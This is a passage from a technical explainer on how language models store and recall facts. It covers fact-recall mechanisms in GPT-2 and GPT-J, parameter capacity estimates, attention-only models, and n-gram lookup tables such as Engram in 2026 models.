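This is good evidence that the last layer of GPT-2 small mostly adjusts predictions and retrieves few facts. It shows little about the middle layers, and Balogh did not find the same structure when he looked for it in the other 11 layers. He suggests that the middle feed-forward layers promote the right answer and the last one only corrects a nearly finished prediction. His claim that ROME changes "routing decisions, not stored facts" goes beyond his experiments, because ROME usually edits the middle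 layers. His findings are a bigger problem for Dai and colleagues, because the neurons they identified were mostly in the top layers. But their neurons for different kinds of facts hardly overlapped, so BERT may work differently, as Balogh acknowledges.

### How a model recalls who owns Beats Music

Dai, Meng and their colleagues mainly asked where a fact is stored. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how it gets from the parameters to the answer. They used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with about 1,200 prompts for each model that it had completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", followed by "Apple".

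**The early layers add information about the subject.** The vector at "Music" can't depend on the later words "is owned by", so the model has to add facts about Beats Music there without information about which one will complete the prompt. To measure this, the researchers applied vocabulary projection to the vector at the subject's last token, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the subject "Iron Man", the top tokens in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".

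The embedding table supplied only a little of this. In GPT-2 XL, averaging the rows for the subject's tokens gave a share of 4%. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers, at this position only, reduced the share in layer 40 by about 88%, while switching off attention layers there reduced it by less than 30%. As with causal tracing, part of the 88% may reflect a failure to recognise the name, since a model has to identify Iron Man before it can add facts about him.

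**The relation reaches the last position.** The information that the prompt asks about an owner has to reach the last position, "by". To find out when this happens, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to other positions, a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. The layers where this mattered most came before those where blocking attention to the subject mattered most.

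**Attention extracts the answer.** Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. To find out what information attention moves to the last position, the researchers applied vocabulary projection to the attention layers' outputs there. For 68% of prompts, the highest-scoring token in at least one layer was the model's final answer, compared with 31% for feed-forward outputs at the same position.

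The attention layers do more than copy the most prominent token from the subject. When an attention layer ranked the answer first, the answer's average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000, which is in the top 2% of a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens. So the vector at "Music" may already rank "Apple" above most words, along with many other words related to the company, and the attention heads then select it. Replacing the subject's vectors with those from the earliest layers, before the feed-forward layers had added much, made the attention layers rank the answer first up to 50% less often.

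Attention heads also seem to store some of the links between subjects and answers. Geva and colleagues combined each head's value-output part with the embedding table, as in the method that reads relations from a head's parameters. In 30% of the cases where attention produced the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39% in GPT-J, at least one head had the answer among its ten highest-scoring tokens for one of the subject's tokens. These links were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL, some of which held hundreds of them. The method uses the raw embedding rows instead of the enriched vectors that heads read, so the true share could be higher or lower.

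### Several weak hints that add up to an answer

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that the last step in Pythia-2.8B combines several mechanisms. In the example "The Colosseum is in the country of", followed by "Italy", some attention heads read mainly from "Colosseum" and raise the scores of words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others read mainly from "country" and raise the scores of many countries. A third kind does both. The feed-forward layers at the last position also raise the scores of countries in general, not Italy in particular.

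Made-up scores show how the right answer can win:

| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that read "Colosseum" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Heads that read "country" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Feed-forward layers at the last position | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Only the sum of the sources identifies Italy. This also explains why such models rank some other words highly, since incorrect countries and irrelevant facts about the Colosseum each get part of the total.

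The heads that attend to the subject extract facts about it even when those facts are irrelevant to the prompt. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for example, a head that extracts sports still raises the score of "basketball". The output of the heads that attend to the relation depends little on the subject. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from other prompts, the model did no worse on average. They found signs that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models. The evidence comes from a small, hand-written set of facts, limited to prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions. The researchers studied GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia more briefly and found similar mechanisms.

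Much of fact recall still happens in attention, and what a head extracts can be very specific. One head in Pythia extracts "basketball" but no other sport. This head is closer to a detector for basketball players than to a general store of relations, but it still needs the earlier layers to mark Michael Jordan as a basketball player. If a fact is the link from "Colosseum" to "Italy", then the feed-forward layers hold much of the specific information about the Colosseum, and the heads hold much of what is needed to extract the country from that information.

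The same account may explain the reversal curse. Training on "A is B" strengthens the layers that add information at A and the heads that extract B from it, but not the separate path that would start from B. In a model with separate input and output tables, even the tokens of A have different vectors as input and as output.

### Newer models and the question of experts

Most of these experiments used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and none of the central ones used a model released after 2023. Surveys from 2026 still rely heavily on these experiments. In *The AI Hippocampus*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) present storage in feed-forward layers and storage in attention as competing hypotheses, each supported by evidence. They also describe work on "knowledge circuits" by Yao and colleagues, who treat a fact as a set of connections between heads and feed-forward layers. That view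 fits the three-step account better than either hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues keep to describing feed-forward layers as memories with keys and values.

ROME changes the matrix that holds the values in a feed-forward layer. Jia and colleagues mention a 2024 comparison by Qiu and colleagues in which changing the keys was generally more effective than changing the values. If both kinds of change can alter a fact, a successful edit doesn't show which matrix stored it.

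The experiments also don't show whether particular experts store facts, because the models tested have a single feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts architecture does limit which experts can contribute at each token. The router in DeepSeek-V3 chooses 8 experts per layer, so at the position of "Music" in "Beats Music", only 464 of the 14,848 routed experts, about 3%, can add to the residual stream. Anything else the feed-forward layers add there must come from the shared experts or the three ordinary layers at the start.

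But 464 is still a large number, and the router chooses experts from the current vector, which depends on the preceding words as well as the name. The same fact might therefore need copies in several experts, or it might be mainly in the shared expert, which processes every token. An edit to one expert could also fail when a different wording sends the token to another expert. To show that an expert holds facts about Beats Music, researchers would have to switch it off and find that the model loses those facts in many wordings but still recognises the name and keeps other facts that use the same expert. Showing that the router often sends company names to that expert would not be enough.

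## How many facts can the parameters hold, and could attention hold them too?

A transformer can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter if each fact appears often enough in its training data. The figure is about the same for models with no feed-forward layers, so attention layers can store facts too, although they seem to learn them more slowly. If a model stores most of its facts in its feed-forward layers, that is probably mainly because those layers contain most of its parameters.

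### Counting knowledge in bits

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing one of 200 equally likely birthplaces takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.64 bits. Real facts are hard to measure this way, because nobody knows how many bits an encyclopedia contains or how much of it a model could have guessed. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing people. A program drew each person's details at random and put them into varied English sentences.

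| Detail | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Main subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The biographies also give the city where each person works, but this adds no bits because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters. With 160 million possible names and 100,000 people, each name adds log₂ 1,600 ≈ 10.6 bits, which brings the total for the whole set to about 5.8 million bits.

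A model that gives the right birth city a probability p has learned log₂(200p) bits. That is 7.64 bits if the model is certain, 6.64 if p is one half, and zero if it guesses at random among the 200 cities. Allen-Zhu and Li trained versions of GPT-2 with 1 million to 500 million parameters on up to 10 million people, then added up the bits each model had learned and divided by its number of parameters. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models reached at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. The number of layers and their width made little difference. At 2 bits per parameter, about 3 million parameters would be enough for the 100,000 people.

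Most of this knowledge was usable outside the original sentences. After training on questions and answers about half of the people, the models could answer questions about the other half. The figure of two bits does depend on several conditions:

| Condition | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 |
| 100 exposures | 1 |
| 1,000 exposures, parameters then rounded to 8 bits | 2 |
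| 1,000 exposures, parameters then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 |
| 1,000 exposures, mixture of 32 experts per layer | about 1.5 |
| 100 exposures, with 7/8 of the text about 100 million other people | as low as 0.05 |

An 8-bit parameter can't hold more than 8 bits, so these models reached a quarter of the theoretical maximum. The mixture of experts lost little capacity even though it used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token. This supports using the total parameter count, rather than the active count, to estimate how much such a model can store. The loss in the last row could also affect models trained on ordinary web text, since much of it consists of details that a model will rarely see again. Adding a special token to the start of each useful biography reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

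### What a 7-billion-parameter model could hold

At two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. That is enough for the details of almost 300 million invented people, not counting their names. Allen-Zhu and Li believe, but have not measured, that it is also more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. By their count, these sources contain about 20.5 billion words, so the estimate is right only if they hold less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word on average.

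*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a much less optimistic estimate by Lu and colleagues, that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The two estimates concern different collections of facts, but they differ so much that neither is a safe guide to what a real 7B model knows. The figure of 14 billion bits is also extrapolated from models at most a fourteenth the size of a 7B model, and it assumes that the model sees each fact 1,000 times in training. For facts that occur only 100 times, the capacity would be 7 billion bits.

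### Why another study found 3.6 bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences instead of facts. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The sequences had no patterns to learn, so a model could predict the next token better than chance only by memorising them. The researchers calculated how many bits the model would save if used to compress the sequences, and counted those bits as memorised.

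As the training set grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.9 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 complete sequences. Capacity averaged across many small models was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision raised it by only 9%.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* calls this a refinement of the two-bit estimate, but the two studies measured different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts. Their models also needed parameters to learn how English sentences work and how to find a birthday in differently worded text, which lowered the ratio of bits to parameters. Morris and colleagues counted everything the model stored, in a task with nothing else to learn. They also trained for longer, and would have repeated a set of 36,000 sequences about 57,000 times.

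A 7B model could hold about 25 billion bits at the higher rate, but that figure estimates raw storage. Ordinary text leaves less room for separate facts. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web pages, the models memorised individual texts until they were full, then increasingly replaced that memorisation with patterns that apply to many texts.

### How one matrix can hold many facts

These ratios don't explain how a block of numbers can hold facts at all. The simplest method is an outer-product memory, which researchers have studied since the 1970s. Represent each fact as a key vector k, such as a country, and a value vector v, such as its continent. Multiply every number in v by every number in k to get a matrix, and add the matrices for all the facts:

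W = v_1 k_1ᵀ + v_2 k_2ᵀ + … + v_F k_Fᵀ

Reading the memory with a vector x gives

W x = (k_1 · x) v_1 + (k_2 · x) v_2 + … + (k_F · x) v_F

This looks like the equation for a plain feed-forward layer without its non-linear function, but here all the facts share one matrix, and no row or column belongs to a single fact.

Suppose the keys are Norway = (1, 0) and Kenya = (0.6, 0.8), and the values are Europe = (1, 0) and Africa = (0, 1). The matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying it by Norway's key gives 1 for Europe and 0.6 for Africa, and multiplying it by Kenya's key gives 0.6 for Europe and 1 for Africa. The higher score is for the right continent in both cases, even though the keys overlap.

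Adding Ghana = (0.6, −0.8), which is also in Africa, changes the second row to (1.2, 0). Kenya and Ghana still give the right answer, with 0.72 for Africa and 0.6 for Europe. But Norway now gives 1 for Europe and 1.2 for Africa, which is wrong. Each African country has a dot product of only 0.6 with Norway, but the two add up to more than the 1 from the correct fact.

Real models have far more dimensions, and random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If keys and values are random vectors of length one in d dimensions, each unrelated fact raises or lowers a wrong answer's score by about 1/d. Over F facts these changes partly cancel, so the total interference is about √F/d, while the right answer scores about 1.

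A matrix with d = 768, the width of GPT-2 small, has 590,000 parameters. With 10,000 facts, the typical interference is 0.13 and the highest of the 10,000 wrong scores is about 0.5, so the right answer still scores higher. With 100,000 facts, the typical interference is 0.41 and the highest wrong score is about 1.8, so the matrix usually returns a wrong answer. If the keys had to be exactly perpendicular, the matrix could hold only 768 facts.

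The interference depends on F/d², so a matrix twice as wide can hold roughly four times as many facts, with four times as many parameters. Capacity therefore grows almost in proportion to the parameter count, as it did in the trained models. The calculation also applies if the matrix is the value-output part of an attention head rather than part of a feed-forward layer.

### Feed-forward layers built to hold facts

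If you know which facts a layer should hold, you can calculate its parameters without training it. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple method that uses three neurons for every possible pair of a subject and an answer. One of the three supplies the answer. For the pair Jack and Boston, that neuron's key is the vector for "Jack" plus the vector for "was born in", and its value is the vector for "Boston". All the vectors are perpendicular, and each neuron squares the match between its key and the input. Given "Jack" and "was born in", the neuron for Jack and Boston matches both parts and contributes 2² = 4 to Boston, while every other city gets 2 in total from neurons that match one part. The method is reliable but wasteful, since 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers need 3 million neurons.

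More efficient recipes spread each fact over many neurons. The theoretical minimum for F facts with F possible answers is proportional to F log F, because each answer takes log F bits and each parameter can hold only so many. Leaving out constant factors, the guarantees are:

| Recipe | Parameters needed | Vectors it works for |
|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues, 2024 | F log¹² F | Evenly spread in all directions |
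| Dugan and colleagues, December 2025 | F log F / ρ² | Almost any |
| Garcia and colleagues, July 2026 | F log F | Evenly spread; more parameters otherwise |

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes an MLP that first converts each key into a short code for its answer, then expands the code to full width. The code needs only about log F numbers because it only has to distinguish the answers, not reproduce their vectors exactly. Tightly clustered answers need longer codes, and ρ measures how easy the answers are to tell apart. In tests, this method needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the 2024 method.

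In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) return to the outer-product memory. They give the neurons random incoming weights and build the output matrix by adding outer products of the answers and the neurons' activations. This approximately squares the match between any two keys. In the continent example, Norway's match with Kenya and Ghana falls from 0.6 to 0.36. Africa then scores 0.72 and Europe scores 1, so the memory gets all three countries right. The best version of this recipe needed 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the 2024 one, and 15 to 63 times fewer inside a transformer.

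Layers trained in the ordinary way still needed about 20 times fewer parameters than Dugan and colleagues' layers, and 6 to 10 times fewer than the best of Garcia and colleagues'. The recipes explain how capacity can grow at the observed rate, but trained layers must use some more efficient arrangement.

### Swapping one set of facts for another

A layer can hold a fact that the rest of the transformer fails to retrieve. Dugan and colleagues tested this with sequences of meaningless tokens that contain one key, after which a one-layer transformer has to produce the matching value. They fixed the feed-forward layer and trained the rest. To make this work, they made four changes to the transformer:

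- The transformer and the feed-forward layer used the same vectors for keys and values.
- The residual connections were absent, so nothing could bypass the layer.
- Training could not alter the normalisation before the layer.
- The attention layer's value and output matrices passed vectors on unchanged.

The second and fourth changes also prevent attention from supplying facts stored in its own parameters. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can use a fact-storing layer when it has no alternative, but it can't show that ordinary training would put the facts there.

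Attention also delivers a slightly blurred key, because it mixes in some of the surrounding tokens. Layers that hold the most facts tend to be the most sensitive to this blurring, so Dugan and colleagues found a trade-off between how much a layer stores and how much of it the transformer can retrieve. Garcia and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. The right answer has to outscore the others by a clear margin, because when the margin is narrow, blurring the key can put a wrong answer ahead.

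Once the transformer can use one such layer, researchers can replace it with another. Dugan and colleagues did this with sentences about books and their authors. When the new layer held a completely new set of facts, the transformer gave the new answers with over 99% accuracy, and its error on other words rose by about 3%. When Garcia and colleagues changed 10% of the facts this way, the edited model scored 0.999 out of 1 on a combined measure of new facts, unchanged facts and other wordings. The best earlier editing method scored 0.550. However, the replaced layer contained only facts. In an ordinary model, it would also contain grammar, set phrases and parts of calculations, all of which a replacement would have to reproduce.

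### Models without feed-forward layers

Attention could, in principle, store facts too. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) studies one-layer transformers whose embedding tables are random and fixed. According to *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), the result is that such a model can store every fact about N subjects and R relations with roughly N × R parameters, in either the attention layer or the feed-forward layer. For 1,000 subjects and 10 relations, that means about 10,000 parameters, multiplied by some logarithmic factors. In the attention version, the value matrices hold the facts. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not whether training would find them.

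Allen-Zhu and Li found evidence that attention layers can store facts too. They shrank the feed-forward layers of their GPT-2 models to a quarter of the usual size, and removed them completely in other models. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, all these models still stored about two bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, shrinking the layers made almost no difference, but removing them reduced the number of bits stored per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5.

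Removing the feed-forward layers lowers a model's total capacity even when the capacity per parameter stays the same. GPT-2 small has about 88 million parameters by Allen-Zhu and Li's count, which leaves out unused rows of the embedding table. Without its feed-forward layers it would have about 31 million, so at two bits per parameter its capacity would fall from 176 million bits to 62 million. To store as much as before, the model would need more or wider attention layers.

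Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, made this exchange directly. They trained a model with 20 attention layers, no feed-forward layers and 24 million parameters on 105 billion tokens, mostly of synthetic text about reasoning. They compared it with three standard models:

| What the standard model has in common | Its blocks | Its parameters | Extra perplexity without feed-forward layers |
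|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 20 | 87M | 60% |
| Computation in training | 9 | 43M | 30% |
| Number of parameters | 4 | 24M | 0.5% |

The last figure comes from two pairs of training runs. In a third pair, the standard model's training became unstable and it finished behind the attention-only model. With equal numbers of parameters, the attention-only model does almost as well as the standard one on this text. The gap fell from 4.7% after 5 billion tokens to 1.9% after 30 billion, so more training helped the attention-only model catch up, just as more exposures did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. On educational web pages, the gap was 4% after about 31 billion tokens.

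Ndubuaku and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to weaker recall from the parameters, but the evidence is mixed. After the longest training, the attention-only model was behind only on the text of questions, where there is little earlier text to draw on. But it was slightly ahead on memorisation exercises, where the researchers had predicted its largest deficit. Missing facts are also only one of many reasons why question text is hard to predict. The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 87 million parameters.

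### Freezing attention instead of removing layers

*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* gives feed-forward layers a larger role. It tests how many of 262,144 random pairs small transformers can memorise when some of their parts are frozen at random values. The answer in each pair is one of 512 options, so it carries 9 bits of information. The paper also tests retrieval, in which the model has to find a value among up to 30 pairs in the prompt. One variant replaces attention with a fixed random mixture of positions that is the same for every text.

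| What stayed fixed | Pairs memorised | Bits per trained parameter | Retrieval from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 2.98 | 100% |
| Queries and keys | 69% | 2.25 | 97% |
| The whole attention pattern | 67% | 2.18 | 11% |
| Feed-forward layers | 19% | 1.13 | 100% |

Memorising pairs and retrieving information from the prompt evidently depend on different parts of the model. A model whose attention pattern ignored the text still memorised two thirds of the pairs but could hardly find anything in its prompt, while one with random feed-forward layers retrieved perfectly but memorised little.

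The 1.13-bit result need not contradict Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that attention-only models lose no capacity per parameter, because here the feed-forward layers were frozen at random values rather than removed. They still added their outputs to the residual stream, and the trained parameters had to compensate for them. The comparison also slightly understates the capacity of the standard model, which had memorised every pair and might have held more.

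Learned queries and keys also improved memorisation. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, the standard model has 66,048 more trained parameters than the version with fixed queries and keys, and it memorised 100% of the pairs instead of 69%. The gain is about 11 bits for each additional parameter, far more than either estimate of what one parameter can store, so the learned queries and keys must have helped the rest of the model to store more.

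### Why facts may follow the parameters

These experiments make it unlikely that facts must be stored in feed-forward layers. In tracing experiments on ordinary models, much of the information about a subject appears in those layers, but a typical block has at least twice as many feed-forward parameters as attention parameters, so most facts would be there even if every parameter stored the same amount.

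DeepSeek-V3's attention layers contain only 1.7% of its parameters, but at two bits per parameter they could store about 23 billion bits, more than Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for a whole 7B model. Nobody has measured how much of this capacity DeepSeek-V3 uses for facts, and much of it may be used to move information between positions.

Developers also have good reasons to keep feed-forward layers. In Ndubuaku and colleagues' comparison at equal size, the attention-only model needed about twice as much computation per token in training. Allen-Zhu and Li's results at 100 exposures suggest another advantage, since many facts are rare in real training text. Attention layers could eventually learn such facts, but the text may never repeat them often enough.

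## Can knowledge be kept in lookup tables instead?

Some knowledge can be kept in lookup tables. Several large models released in 2026 have a table with rows for short phrases, such as "the Milky Way", in addition to their attention and feed-forward layers. When DeepSeek moved about a quarter of a model's spare parameters from its experts to such a table, the model improved on all 27 tests of knowledge, reasoning, reading, code and mathematics. The gains on tests of factual recall were among the smallest. The table probably stores some facts, but it also seems to help recognise names and set phrases, which the early layers would otherwise have to do.

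### From a phrase to a row

An n-gram is a run of n tokens. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion pairs and 2 quadrillion triples, so a table can't have a row for each. Developers instead use a hash function, a fixed arithmetic rule that turns an n-gram into a row number.

*Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule that the Chinese company Meituan uses to assign a pair of tokens to a row in a lookup table. The rule multiplies the first token's number by the vocabulary size, adds the second token's number, divides by the number of rows and keeps the remainder. Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens, "Milky" is number 4 and "Way" is number 7. The pair gets 4 × 10 + 7 = 47, and in a table with 7 rows the remainder is 5. If "By" is 1 and "the" is 9, "By the" gets 19. The remainder is again 5, so the two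 phrases share a row, which is called a collision.

A second table with 11 rows separates 47 and 19, because they leave remainders of 3 and 8. Real models therefore look up each phrase in several tables and combine the results. A table with 20 rows, twice the vocabulary size, would make many pairs collide, because the first token would affect the row only through whether its number is odd or even. Liu and colleagues found that collisions rise sharply when the number of rows is close to a multiple of the vocabulary size.

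The hash function has no learned parameters and needs only the tokens, so a computer can find the rows before it runs the first layer. This allows the table to stay in the computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and larger than the memory on the graphics chip. The computer can't find experts this early, because the router chooses them using the current vector.

### How Engram uses the row

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced Engram, a phrase table developed at DeepSeek and Peking University. Suppose each word is one token and the model has reached "Great" in "Alexander the Great".

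1. **Merging tokens.** Engram first treats tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space as the same token. This shrinks the vocabulary by 23%, so "apple" and "Apple" don't need separate rows.
2. **Looking up rows.** It looks up the pair "the Great" and the triple "Alexander the Great", using eight hash functions for each, and joins the 16 short rows into one vector, e.
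3. **Checking the context.** Two learned matrices turn e into a key, k = W_K e, and a value, v = W_V e. A gate compares the key with the residual stream h at "Great":

 gate = sigmoid( norm(h) · norm(k) / √d )

4. **Adding the result.** The model adds the value, multiplied by the gate, to the residual stream, and then runs the block's attention and feed-forward layers as usual.

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Ignoring learned scaling factors, normalised vectors have length √d, so the input to the sigmoid is √d times the cosine similarity of h and k. In a model of width 2,560, a similarity of 0.05 sets the gate to 0.93 and a similarity of −0.05 sets it to 0.07. A slight mismatch is therefore enough to almost shut out a row that belongs to another phrase or another sense of the same phrase.

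Cheng and colleagues' models have four parallel residual streams, each with its own gate. In a smaller test model, removing the gate, the separate gates for each stream or the merging of tokens hurt performance most. Engram also mixes the gated values of nearby positions, but this step made little difference. The researchers found high gate values at the ends of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". They showed only the gates that best matched such phrases, out of eight per token, and noted that some others had no interpretable pattern.

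### Experts or table rows?

In a model of fixed size, parameters used for a phrase table can't be used for experts. Cheng and colleagues trained models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, of which each token used about a tenth. They kept the total and the number used per token fixed, and divided the other nine tenths between experts and the table.

The best models had 20% to 25% of the spare parameters in the table. At the larger size, this split lowered the loss, the average prediction error, from 1.7248 to 1.7109. That is a modest gain, about 1.4% lower perplexity, but it required no extra parameters or computation per token. With 60% of the spare parameters in the table, the model did about as well as one with no table.

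Since nine tenths of the parameters were spare, that break-even point is about 54% of the whole model. Liu and colleagues found a similar limit, about half, for a simpler table that has no gate and is averaged with the ordinary embedding row. They also found that a table beats extra experts only if the model already has many experts. With few experts, adding more lowers the loss quickly, but each further expert helps less.

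Both groups judged the split mainly by prediction error, which may not be the best guide. Alibaba's Qwen team reports in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) that enlarging the phrase table kept lowering prediction error after test scores had levelled off. For a fixed number of parameters, the split with the lowest prediction error also did not have the highest test scores.

### Why reasoning improved more than trivia

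Cheng and colleagues then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts per layer, plus two shared ones. The other had 55 per layer and a lookup table with 5.7 billion parameters.

| Test | Experts only | With table | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 50.9% | 55.9% | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science questions) | 70.1% | 73.8% | 3.7 |
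| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 57.4% | 60.4% | 3.0 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 37.8% | 40.8% | 3.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 48.8% | 50.7% | 1.9 |
| PopQA (facts about people, places and works) | 19.2% | 19.4% | 0.2 |

The paper's abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but that is the gain on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the exam. The results also don't separate reasoning from knowledge as clearly as the abstract suggests. Scores rose by 4.7 points on C-Eval, a Chinese exam, and by 7.5 on a test of classical Chinese poetry, but by only 0.2 on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Still, it is surprising that a large memory improved trivia scores so little.

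The researchers' explanation is that an ordinary model uses its early layers to rebuild familiar names from their tokens. They cite an example from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who decoded a model's vector at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, the vector represented a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4 it represented a royal title, and it didn't represent Diana herself until layer 6. A table can supply information about "Princess of Wales" in one step, which leaves those layers free for other work. It could do the same for a word that the tokenizer splits into two or three pieces.

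Three findings support this account. With vocabulary projection, the early layers of the models with a table were closer to their final predictions than those of the models without one. At the last token of a name, the vectors in layer 5 of the model with a table were most similar to those in about layer 12 of the model without one. In a 12-layer test model, a single table worked best in layer 2 and was less useful in deeper layers.

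None of this directly explains the gain on BBH. The comparison of layers 5 and 12 used only names, where a phrase table should help most, so it doesn't show that the model has seven extra layers for reasoning. The placement result could also be because information that arrives early is available to more layers. A more direct test would be to remove a few layers from the model with a table and check whether it still reasons as well as the model without a table.

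The table also helped with long texts, perhaps because attention heads no longer had to connect neighbouring tokens. After further training on texts of up to 32,768 tokens, the models had to find several pieces of information hidden in a long text. The model without a table was 84.2% accurate, and the model with one was 97.0% accurate. To rule out that the model with the table was simply better overall, Cheng and colleagues used an earlier version of it that had the same loss as the other model. Some other long-text scores fluctuated by several points between versions, but this gain was much larger.

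### Switching the table off

To find out what the table contributes, Cheng and colleagues switched off its output in the trained model. The model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading tests, where the answer is in the text. The researchers call the table the "primary repository for parametric knowledge".

The size of the drop is a reason to doubt this. Without the table, the model still had 21 billion parameters, but its TriviaQA score fell from 50.7% to about 15%, which is 29% of the original score. A 4.1-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on the same text, without a table, scored 33.0%. So either the larger model had stored very few facts outside its table, or it couldn't retrieve the ones it had.

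The second possibility fits the researchers' explanation of how the table helps. If the layers rely on the table to recognise a name, switching it off may stop them recalling facts about that name, even if the experts store those facts. Causal tracing has the same problem when it adds noise to a subject's name. Scores on reading tests would fall less, because the passage supplies the facts. The researchers also caution that the model was not trained with the table off.

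Before its table was switched off, the model answered only slightly more trivia questions than the model without a table, which suggests that the table largely did work that experts would otherwise have done. Enlarging the table from 5.7 to 18.5 billion parameters raised the TriviaQA score by only another 1.1 points and the PopQA score by 1.8, although the researchers think the larger table needed more training.

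Vocabulary projection could help separate the two explanations. If the value vector for "Space Needle" strongly favours "Seattle" before any later layer has processed it, the table holds that fact. If it only marks the phrase as the name of a particular building, the fact must come from elsewhere.

### Phrase tables in released models

Three developers have released large models with such tables:

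| Model | Rest of the model | Phrase table | Table's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552B | 196B | 26% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125B | 51B | 29% |
| LongCat-2.0 | about 1,465B | 135B | 8% |

DeepSeek and Qwen list the table's parameters separately, while Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* includes them in the total of 1.6 trillion. Raschka lists a later Meituan model of the same size, released in November 2026, also with a table of about 135 billion parameters. The earlier and much smaller LongCat-Flash-Lite has over 30 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters in the table, close to Liu and colleagues' limit of half.

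*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives enough detail to check the size of its table. The model has two Engram modules, one in the second layer and one in the fifteenth. Each covers runs of two, three and four tokens with eight hash functions per length, so there are 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 separate tables. With about 16 million rows of 256 numbers each, they hold

48 × 16 million × 256 = 197 billion parameters

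For each token, the model reads one row from each table, for a total of 12,288 numbers. The four-token runs are a change from the original design. Cheng and colleagues had found them slightly harmful in a table of 1.6 billion parameters, probably because they took space from more common pairs and triples. They thought four-token runs might help in a larger table.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a single phrase table, in its second layer. *Qwen3.8 Flash Next GGUF*, a copy of the model's description, lists 20 million entries for pairs and triples. Raschka counts about 320 million rows across 16 hash functions, which matches 20 million for each function. The table has 51 billion parameters, or about 160 numbers per row, so 16 rows together have 2,560 numbers, the width of the model.

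This storage adds little to the running time. Cheng and colleagues attached a table with 100 billion parameters to models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and kept it in ordinary memory. The models generated text 1.9% and 2.8% more slowly, respectively. In a compressed version of the Qwen model used in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), the lookup table takes up 47.7 of the model's 115 gigabytes, and none of it is kept on the graphics chips.

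It is harder to tell how much the tables improve these released models. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next beats its predecessor, which has 397 billion parameters, on 8 of 14 tests, but besides adding a table, its developers changed the attention layers, the residual stream and the training method.

### Turning feed-forward layers into a table

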